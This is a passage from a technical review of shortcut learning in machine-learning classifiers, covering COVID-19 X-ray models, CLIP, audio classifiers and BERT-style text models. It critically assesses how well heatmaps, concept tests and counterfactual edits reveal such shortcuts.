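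The networks described in the first section lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The study measured performance by AUC, so "half" presumably refers to the part above 0.5, the score for guessing. A fall from 0.98 to 0.74, for example, would halve that part. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found a similar pattern in three published COVID-19 models, whose AUCs were all above 0.93 on test images from their own dataset and clearly lower on images from elsewhere.

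A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the networks were too complex, but the performance of simpler models also dropped. They also considered whether the Spanish patients had milder disease, with a positive laboratory test but no visible signs on the X-ray. A gap remained even when they counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist.

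The team then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using a single black one. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. On one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners.

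The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network redraws images and another learns to distinguish the results from real ones. It could turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. Some of its changes made medical sense, such as making the lungs cloudier, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. These changes show how the positive and negative X-rays in the data differed, but a classifier may not use all of those differences.

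To test whether the classifiers used the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the negative X-ray's odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log odds) and divided the positive X-ray's odds by about 280 (a fall of 5.63). For comparison, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the p-values, about four of these raised the negative X-ray's odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

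These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps. However, they cover only individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker determined the diagnosis.

The researchers also conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared at the Spanish hospitals, and they argue that shortcuts produced some of the rest, since shoulder position differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets. That seems likely, but the conclusion is an inference, because they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from such cues.

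Looking at only a few heatmaps could have been misleading. Janizek said in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many. *The pitfalls of using open data* describes a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM heatmaps, which often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas typical of COVID-19.

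Even 500 heatmaps may not reveal which cue a model uses. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that the positive and negative images in COVIDx, the dataset behind those three models, differed in sharpness and contrast. A model can use sharpness anywhere in an image, but a heatmap shows only which areas the model relied on, not which property of them. If bones lit up because of their crisp edges, the reviewers could not have told from the heatmaps that sharpness was the cue. The same study found no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled.

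Better data can produce a model that performs more consistently across datasets, though with less impressive scores. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the model's own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The model detected only about half of the positive patients at the threshold its developers chose.

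### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a foundation model, which has learned from a huge amount of data without labels for any particular task. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers. Any shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to every classifier they build on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts before choosing a task. There is no class score to explain at that stage, so they explained why a model treats two images as similar. The similarity is the sum of the products of the two images' numbers. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on each of the numbers and gives a score to every pair of regions:

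score for a pair of regions = sum over the numbers of (relevance of the region in image 1 × relevance of the region in image 2)

They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. The model scored two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had lettering on them.

A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative patients. It was right about every negative image from one American source. But among negative images from the online COVID-19 collection, which often had lettering too, it misclassified 40% as positive. That figure is rough because the test set had only 25 such images. A developer would have needed to know each image's source to discover the problem from the scores, but could have found it with BiLRP using only the images and the model.

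The original CLIP also responded to text. It matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, and when the researchers put that logo on every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the truck itself, and the logo barely affected them. On pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures and ignored the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all had people in them, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins and from 86.2% to 84.2% with a network trained with labels.

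Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. CLIP learns to match images with text, and lettering and faces help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match them. The differences between the models fit this account, but the models were also trained on different data.

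A factory inspection system had a less visible shortcut. It stored pictures of flawless products and raised an alarm when a new picture was too far from the nearest stored ones. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with a little relevance scattered over the background. The researchers split the relevance by frequency, separating broad shapes from fine grain, and found that the background relevance came from fine grain. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths the grain away, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

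The team says its work is the first to show that such effects are widespread in models trained without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already examined anomaly detectors like this one and found the effects in at least some cases for every model.

### Models that people can only query

LRP and Expected Gradients need access to a network's parameters, so an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to find candidate shortcuts another way. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) train a more interpretable substitute, a BagNet, on the same data. The BagNet scores each patch of 17 × 17 pixels separately and averages the scores, so its heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributed to its answer.

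They tried this on street scenes that a black-box network had to label "car" or "no car". From the stand-in's heatmaps they took the patches with the highest scores for "car", and kept those where a detailed map of the scene showed no car. Some of these patches contained trash cans or a curb. They then pasted each patch into other positions in its picture and ran the black box on the results. They report that the patches influenced it significantly.

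The pasting matters because the black box may have different shortcuts from the stand-in, so the stand-in's heatmap alone can't show for certain which ones the black box uses. The method also can't find cues that the stand-in doesn't use or cues larger than a patch.

Researchers can explain a closed audio model by silencing parts of a recording. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) do this by adapting LIME to use tenth-of-a-second pieces of audio instead of image patches. To create a shortcut, they added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which would look like a great improvement to anyone who didn't know about the coughs.

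Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extended this from single clips to whole classes in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They silence everything except the most important tenth of each clip and have six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then looks for sounds that recur in the descriptions of 30 clips from the class, a step that SpRAy performs by clustering. The final list includes a sound only if at least three of the six models support it.

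The team trained five classifiers on data in which one class always came with a companion sound, and tested each on clips with and without that sound. The scores are the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier got right:

| Class | Companion sound | Score with it | Score without it | Sounds on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
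| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the classifiers did significantly worse without the companion sound, so the team concluded that those four had learned the shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four sounds, but described wind only as a "continuous sound". It didn't list a clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use the clock sound.

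The bird result is weaker than it looks, because a classifier trained on birds without wind also did better on the windy clips, scoring 0.845 on them and 0.762 on the others. The windy clips were evidently easier for some reason other than a learned wind shortcut, and that could explain nearly half of the drop in the table.

Bolaños and colleagues point out that the companion sounds never appeared on the lists for classifiers trained on clean data. This is weak evidence that the method detects what a classifier uses, because the clean clips contained no laughter or speech of the relevant kind to describe. The dog classifier is the only real test, since its clips contained a clock that it did not use. A better check would be to run the clean-trained applause classifier on clips with laughter and see whether "laughter" still appeared on the list.

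The team reports no false alarms, but it counted only the companion sounds. The list for the clean applause classifier included "beep", which came from cut-off music, and "explosion", which came from the noise of clapping. An auditor who didn't know the classifier was clean would have had to investigate both.

### What the successful cases have in common

In the convincing cases, researchers changed the cue, as Pfungst did. They removed the horse tag, refilled the strips beside the aeroplanes and swapped the markers on the X-rays. They used the heatmap to decide what to change, then checked the model's response to see whether it mattered. In each case, the heatmap alone would have been much weaker evidence.

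The cues that people found most easily were in a specific place and easy to name. A tag in a corner, a letter on an X-ray or laughter in a recording is easy to recognise once an explanation highlights it. Fine grain and sharpness aren't confined to one place, and researchers needed methods designed for those properties to find them.

Most of the researchers also had a good idea of what they were looking for. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had chosen the snowy backgrounds, Bolaños and colleagues had chosen the companion sounds, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected the data sources from the start. The horse tag and the aeroplane strips are better evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of, although people had looked through the heatmaps and missed the aeroplane strips. We can't learn from published successes how often people miss a shortcut, because an audit that misses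 one looks the same as an audit with nothing to find.

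## Whether explanations find a shortcut nobody suspects

Researchers can learn how often explanations miss a shortcut by planting one and showing the explanations to people who don't know about it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed such a test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their scenario, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has no reason to suspect that it relies on a hospital tag. The team concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects, but are ineffective at revealing an unsuspected one. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

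### Building models with a known flaw

The team used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked only one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

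A network trained on such images might still ignore the cue, so the team measured its reliance directly:

reliance score = images that move to the cue's class when the cue is added / images without the cue that the model had put in another class

Suppose a model puts 160 untagged hand X-rays in the four classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 144 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 144/160, or 0.90. The team counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

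They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, made with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The second used influence functions to rank training images. The third was TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The user collects images that show the concept, and TCAV records the activations they produce at one layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to separate these activations from those of other images, which gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then measures how the class score changes along that direction.

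### What the heatmaps showed

To compare heatmaps, the team used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. They read values of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the flawed model's heatmap of an image with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
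- **Unknown cue:** the flawed model's heatmap of an image without the cue, against the normal model's heatmap of the same image. A high value is bad, because the flawed model's heatmap would then give no sign of a problem.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's heatmap of an image with the cue, against either the flawed model's heatmap or the ideal one. A high value is bad, because the normal model would appear to rely on the cue.

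These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, against the flawed model | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row supports the claim that heatmaps can confirm a visible cue. Heatmaps did much worse with the blurred background, where the known-cue values on hand X-rays were only 0.13–0.21. These values are less certain because an appendix table gives 0.49–0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

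False alarms are a serious problem even for someone who suspects the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal model's heatmaps matched the ideal "tag only" heatmap almost as well as the flawed model's did. With the plain gradient, the normal model's heatmaps matched it better, scoring 0.76 against the flawed model's 0.71. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model relied on it. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with their watermark. Guided Backpropagation highlighted a known tag best, but it also gave the worst false alarms on hand X-rays.

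### Concepts and training images

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, and it produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it by name. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the flawed and normal models. An engineer who checked every medically relevant part of the hand could therefore have missed the tag.

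Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments and treating each segment as a candidate. The team tried this, but the tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the tested examples, and the approach was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions helped when the test image had the cue, because more of the highest-ranked training images then had it too. But someone has to choose such a test image and notice what the training images share. A common quality check can even make the flawed model look better. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's class, and relying on the cue can raise that count because every training image with the cue belongs to one class.

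### The study of 200 people

The team also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

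| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unwarned participants didn't conclusively reject the flawed models, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group conclusively rejected them. This may be because TCAV scores named concepts, so a person who suspects the tag can look up its score, but would still have to interpret a heatmap.

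Without a warning, the explanations may have helped a little, since the median rating for flawed models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the three methods. But differences of one point are weak evidence here. Participants who had the warning and saw only predictions gave the flawed models a higher median rating than the normal ones. Those who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, so their caution didn't help them tell flawed models from normal ones.

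This is a harder test than the husky experiment, in which most students noticed the snow. It also doesn't settle how experts would do, since only 51 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Presentation probably matters too. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that clearer charts of biased models made non-experts notice more bias and trust the models less.

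### A problem with the measure for unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues also cite the unknown-cue comparison as evidence that heatmaps fail when nobody suspects the tag, but most of its results don't fit that conclusion well. For three of the four methods, the values for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three datasets, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale or only just above it. By the measure's definition, the flawed and normal models' heatmaps therefore looked quite different even on clean images. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64–0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

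Low similarity doesn't show that the heatmaps work, either. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, and those from two normal networks trained from different random starting points might also have a similarity of only 0.37. The team trained five models of each type and could have compared the normal ones with each other, but the results don't include that baseline, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the tag.

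Even a real difference might not help the engineer, who has no normal version of the model for comparison. The study of 200 people is therefore better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the similarity scores are.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) make a related objection in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. They calculated the scores for an ideal heatmap method and for one that output pure noise. On the unknown-cue measure, the ideal method scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. The two teams evidently calculated similarity differently, since Adebayo and colleagues estimated it at below 0.001 for two random images, so these exact values may not apply to the earlier study. The objection still holds, because interpreting a score requires knowing what a useless method would get.

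### What a trained classifier can see in heatmaps

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models. They taught the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 models in each group, and tested it on explanations from the rest. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and random guessing would score about 50%.

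The images were simple computer-drawn shapes in two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture:

| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Most surprisingly, the classifier could still identify flawed models from heatmaps of images that had no cue and belonged to a class the cue had never marked. On 3dshapes, it did so at least 98% of the time, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of a problem in these heatmaps. On dSprites, its accuracy was 59–69%.

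So heatmaps of clean images can contain information about a shortcut, which suggests that the low similarity values in the earlier study may partly reflect the cue. But unlike the engineer, the classifier had learned from many models with exactly the same planted cue, and the main results don't show whether it would recognise a model that relied on a different one. In addition, the normal models' training data lacked the cue, so the classifier may have detected the cue's presence in the training data rather than a model's reliance on it. A fairer comparison would include models trained on data where the cue was present but useless, as Clark and colleagues did with their balanced watermark.

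Reference models can also help with real images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) looked for reliance on a patient's sex, which people may not be able to see in a scan. They trained a chest X-ray model on 10,000 images, 9,950 of which showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. They also trained a reference model on data balanced by sex, and a third model to recognise sex. For each model, they divided the heatmaps into regions and ranked the regions by typical importance across the whole test set.

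They then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely the suspect model's ranking agrees with the sex model's after accounting for the reference model's ranking. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 on the chest X-rays and moved towards zero as they added training images that broke the pattern. This is good evidence that pooled heatmaps can reveal a cue that a doctor would not see in any single heatmap. But an auditor must first think of sex as a possible shortcut, and needs to know each patient's sex to train the other two models.

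### When the heatmap is in the right place

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can still check whether the heatmap highlights the part of the image an expert would use. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models that pass this check also do better on new data.

They began by training a network to tell drawings with one cross from drawings with two. In the training images, a box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of test images the wrong way round. The team then trained networks with several methods that discourage the use of anything outside a marked area. On these drawings, networks with better test scores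 generally had heatmaps that overlapped more with the crosses.

The relationship broke down on real X-rays. In one dataset, 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one X-ray view, either front-to-back or back-to-front, and the test images reversed the pattern. The team measured overlap as the area shared by the heatmap and the radiologists' boxes, divided by their combined area:

| Training method | Test AUC | Overlap (gradient heatmap) |
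|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling the pixels outside the box | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalising gradients outside the box | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Keeping activations the same when the outside is shuffled | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The model with the best heatmaps scored no better than guessing. The highest test score came from a model whose heatmaps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. On a second dataset, about enlarged hearts, two methods improved both the test score and the heatmaps, but the method with the highest test score did not improve the gradient heatmaps.

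The heatmaps may have been faithful despite these results. The X-ray view changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network could have used that shortcut inside the radiologists' boxes. Its heatmap would then have highlighted the right area even though the network was relying on the shortcut. In the drawings, the box and the crosses were in separate places, which probably explains why the check worked better there. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small datasets with extreme differences between training and test images.

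*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) supports their main point with more kinds of cue. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made a corner patch, the background or a tint over the whole image predict the answer. Training that pushed heatmaps towards the clothing raised the share of heatmap importance there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the cue no longer predicted the answer. In one of the patch experiments, a combined training method reduced reliance on the patch and moved the heatmaps onto the clothing, but the heatmaps became less faithful. The researchers attribute this to the heatmaps having moved further than the model's actual reliance.

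Checking whether a heatmap is in the right place also does little to catch individual errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks at one American site and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each, at that site and at hospitals in California and Vietnam. For every heatmap, they calculated how strongly its importance was concentrated on the chest:

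concentration = share of the heatmap's importance inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

They then tested whether the heatmap score could separate true findings from false ones. For one network, the score's AUC was 0.484 at the original site and 0.618 in Vietnam, compared with 0.646 and 0.685 for the model's own confidence. Adding the score to a confidence-based warning system tuned at the original site never improved the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Vietnam it made the warnings worse. Once confidence was taken into account, findings with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the original site but more likely to be right in Vietnam. This isn't a direct test of shortcut detection, because a model can make mistakes without using a shortcut, but it is strong evidence against treating a heatmap on the lungs as a sign that a diagnosis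 is correct.

### Studies where explanations found the cue

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and varied the share of these patients' images with the cue from none to all. The test data had the same share, so the models' scores rose as the shortcut became stronger.

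They measured how many of the cue's pixels were among the 10% that an explanation ranked highest. SHAP scored very high on the tag but poorly on the lines, perhaps because it scores whole patches and a small tag fits inside one. Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training data contained the shortcut, so it could not show whether a model relied on the shortcut.

The best overall results came from Attri-Net, a model designed to be interpretable. It draws a map for each disease and applies logistic regression to that map, so the prediction depends on the map by construction, although a neural network still draws it. A follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), tested a summary map for the whole disease class instead of one patient's map. The most important 10% of pixels in the summary covered 74.7% of the planted tag. An auditor can check one summary much more easily than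 thousands of heatmaps.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding this kind of shortcut. They scored the explanations only on images where adding the cue had changed the prediction, which is a sensible way to test faithfulness because the model definitely relied on the cue in those images. But an engineer who doesn't know about the cue couldn't select images that way, and the researchers didn't test whether people would notice what the explanations highlighted.

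### Three conditions for finding a shortcut

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once we ask whether someone suspects the cue, whether it occupies a visible place, and whether the inspected images contain it:

| Case | Suspected? | Visible place? | In the inspected images? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on X-rays, Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | SHAP and Attri-Net highlighted it |
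| Blurred background, Adebayo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Heatmaps and TCAV struggled |
| Patient's sex, Achara and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Pooled heatmaps detected it with the help of reference models |
| Tag on horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Researchers noticed it in heatmaps |

A heatmap of a single image can't highlight a shortcut feature that is missing from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a model that learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to influential training images and making heatmaps of those. This approach could help an auditor who has an unexplained error but no suspected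 shortcut, though the researchers had planted this patch themselves.

A cue can be easy to find when it is present and confined to one place. In the audio experiment by Bolaños and colleagues, explanations located the planted coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, though the explanation for a model trained without coughs also gave the cough some importance.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that grouping heatmaps with SpRAy doesn't help find cues spread over the whole image. Reference models can help, but only if the auditor knows what to compare.

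The horse tag shows that suspicion isn't always necessary. Its main benefit is that it tells an auditor which images to choose and what to look for in them. An auditor without a suspect can make up for some of this by looking at more images, chosen at random from the same source as the training data:

chance of seeing the cue at least once = 1 − (1 − share of images with the cue)^(number of images inspected)

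About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. If only 1% had it, the chance would be 10%, and the auditor would need about 300 pictures to raise it to 95%. But a shortcut must affect many images to greatly inflate the test score, so a tag that rare could not raise it by much.

This makes the unknown-cue comparison by Adebayo and colleagues a worst case, because it assumes the engineer inspects only images without the tag. That could happen if the engineer's only X-rays come from a second hospital that doesn't use tags. An engineer who inspected random X-rays from the first hospital would almost certainly see the tag, but would still have to recognise it as a possible problem. Most participants in the study of 200 people apparently failed to do that.

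## Confirming a suspected shortcut and repairing the model

An auditor who has noticed the hospital tag still has to find out whether the model uses it. In the 1,000 X-rays from the first section, the odds of illness are 450 to 50 among tagged images and 50 to 450 among untagged ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 81, where 1 would mean no association. But this ratio describes only the images, so it would be the same whether a model relied on the tag or the lungs.

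The model's predictions can also mislead an auditor. The lung rule, which is right 85% of the time, labels 78% of the tagged images "sick" and 22% of the untagged ones. Its predictions correlate with the tag because most of the tagged patients are sick, even though the rule doesn't use the tag.

A counterfactual edit can show whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut, because it adds or removes one feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. If someone erases the tag from a sick patient's X-ray, a model that relies on the tag will change its answer to "healthy", while a model that relies on the lungs will keep its answer. The edit must not change the correct answer, or a good model would change its output too. This is easy to ensure with a tag in the corner of an image but much harder with a word in a sentence, since deleting "never" usually reverses the meaning.

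### Testing the word "never"

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process for text classifiers. Their main test was a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, because earlier research had established which cues each of them uses on this task. The procedure has five steps:

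1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
2. Software merges duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule does what its description says. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. Statistical tests keep the rules that are associated with a label, first on one part of the data and then on a separate part. The ten best go forward.
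4. A screening test checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the cue is present but that label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o edits the cue out of real examples, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

"Never" became part of a rule that is true whenever the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, from "no" and "not" to "couldn't". The paper's introduction gives "never" alone an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, but its tables show that the figure belongs to the whole rule. The rule matched 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of the pairs it matched were contradictions. In 3,000 pairs with equal numbers of each label, that works out to roughly:

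| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 278 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,722 |

odds ratio = (316 / 278) / (684 / 1,722) = 2.86

The second round of statistics matters because the team tested so many rules. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 possible associations, and about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. The negation rule still passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeated the tests on the 30% of examples they had held back.

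The suspected negation shortcut also passed the screening test. When a hypothesis contained a negation word but didn't contradict the premise, both models answered "contradiction" more often than for pairs without a negation word. This suggests a shortcut, but those pairs might resemble contradictions in some other way, so the team then edited them.

Suppose the premise is "The museum closes on Mondays" and the hypothesis is "The museum never closes". GPT-4o might change the hypothesis to "The museum stays open all week", which still contradicts the premise but contains no negation word. A program then confirms that the rule no longer matches, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each edit that passes, the researchers calculate:

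effect = probability of "contradiction" after the edit − probability before it

A cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01. Across 421 pairs with a negation word, BERT's probability fell by an average of 7.9 points. RoBERTa's also fell enough to pass. Both models therefore seem to use negation words, though a fall from 90% to 82% wouldn't change the answer.

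### Cues that the models did and didn't use

The edits confirmed 9 of the 10 cues for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in each of three training runs. The three cues that only BERT used were all combinations of words associated with contradiction, such as "is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis. Statistics on the training data could not have revealed this difference, because both models had learned from the same data.

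The odds ratio was also a poor guide to how much a cue mattered. The largest effect, a fall of 15.0 points, came from a cue for entailment with an odds ratio of only 3.49: the two sentences share more than two words. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise combined with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, but the edits did not confirm it for either model.

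Ravuru and Srivastava cite that rule as evidence that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. The general point is right, but the example is weak. They had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, and removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did. They calculated that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size, so the models may well use this cue. RoBERTa's result for "is" with "no" is better evidence for the general point. On 78 edited pairs, the edits hardly changed RoBERTa's probability but lowered BERT's by 6.8 points.

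Some edits changed the meaning as well as the cue. A reviewer checked 50 edited sentence pairs and judged that 45 had kept their correct label. The other five were borderline; in one, GPT-4o softened "never" to "rarely". These changes could matter considerably because the measured effects are so small. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model correctly lowered the probability it gave to contradiction by 80 points on those pairs, the average would fall by 8 points even if the model didn't rely on the cue.

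The real distortion is probably smaller, since the five cases were borderline. The three cues that only BERT used are also fairly safe from this objection, because a change in meaning should have affected RoBERTa too. For the other cues, the researchers could add a control by rewriting the same sentences just as heavily while keeping the negation word, much as the COVID-19 team swapped random patches for comparison. They could also remove one cue at a time. Their edits usually removed every known cue in a pair together, so the effect they report for one cue may be partly due to another.

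The procedure confirmed no cues in film reviews, where the task was to tell positive from negative. The statistics had selected rules for words such as "terrible" and "brilliant", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these rules had enough examples to test on BERT, and removing the words changed its probabilities by less than one point on average. The researchers had expected this, because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect.

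How the edits work may also explain part of this result. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so it will usually replace the word with another criticism. The predictions of a crude classifier that only counted negative words would hardly change either. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but not that it judges reviews soundly.

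An auditor also can't learn from edits alone whether a model is wrong to use a cue. In a test on toxic online comments, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell most, by 66.8 points, when GPT-4o removed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a proper reason to call a comment toxic. Removing mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation lowered the probability by 43 to 52 points, which is much more worrying. The effects are similar in size, so someone who understands the task has to judge which cues are shortcuts.

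The first three steps need no model, so they can also screen data before training. Ravuru and Srivastava applied them to a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Among answers to safety questions, those with apologetic wording were much more likely to be the preferred ones (odds ratio 25.5). They did not edit the answers to test whether a reward model's scores would change, so the shortcuts they found are only suspected.

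The rules can only describe patterns that a line of code can check, such as words, lengths and overlaps, so they would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### Ways to repair a model

Once an edit has confirmed a shortcut, the developer can change the training data, the training objective, or how the network processes the cue.

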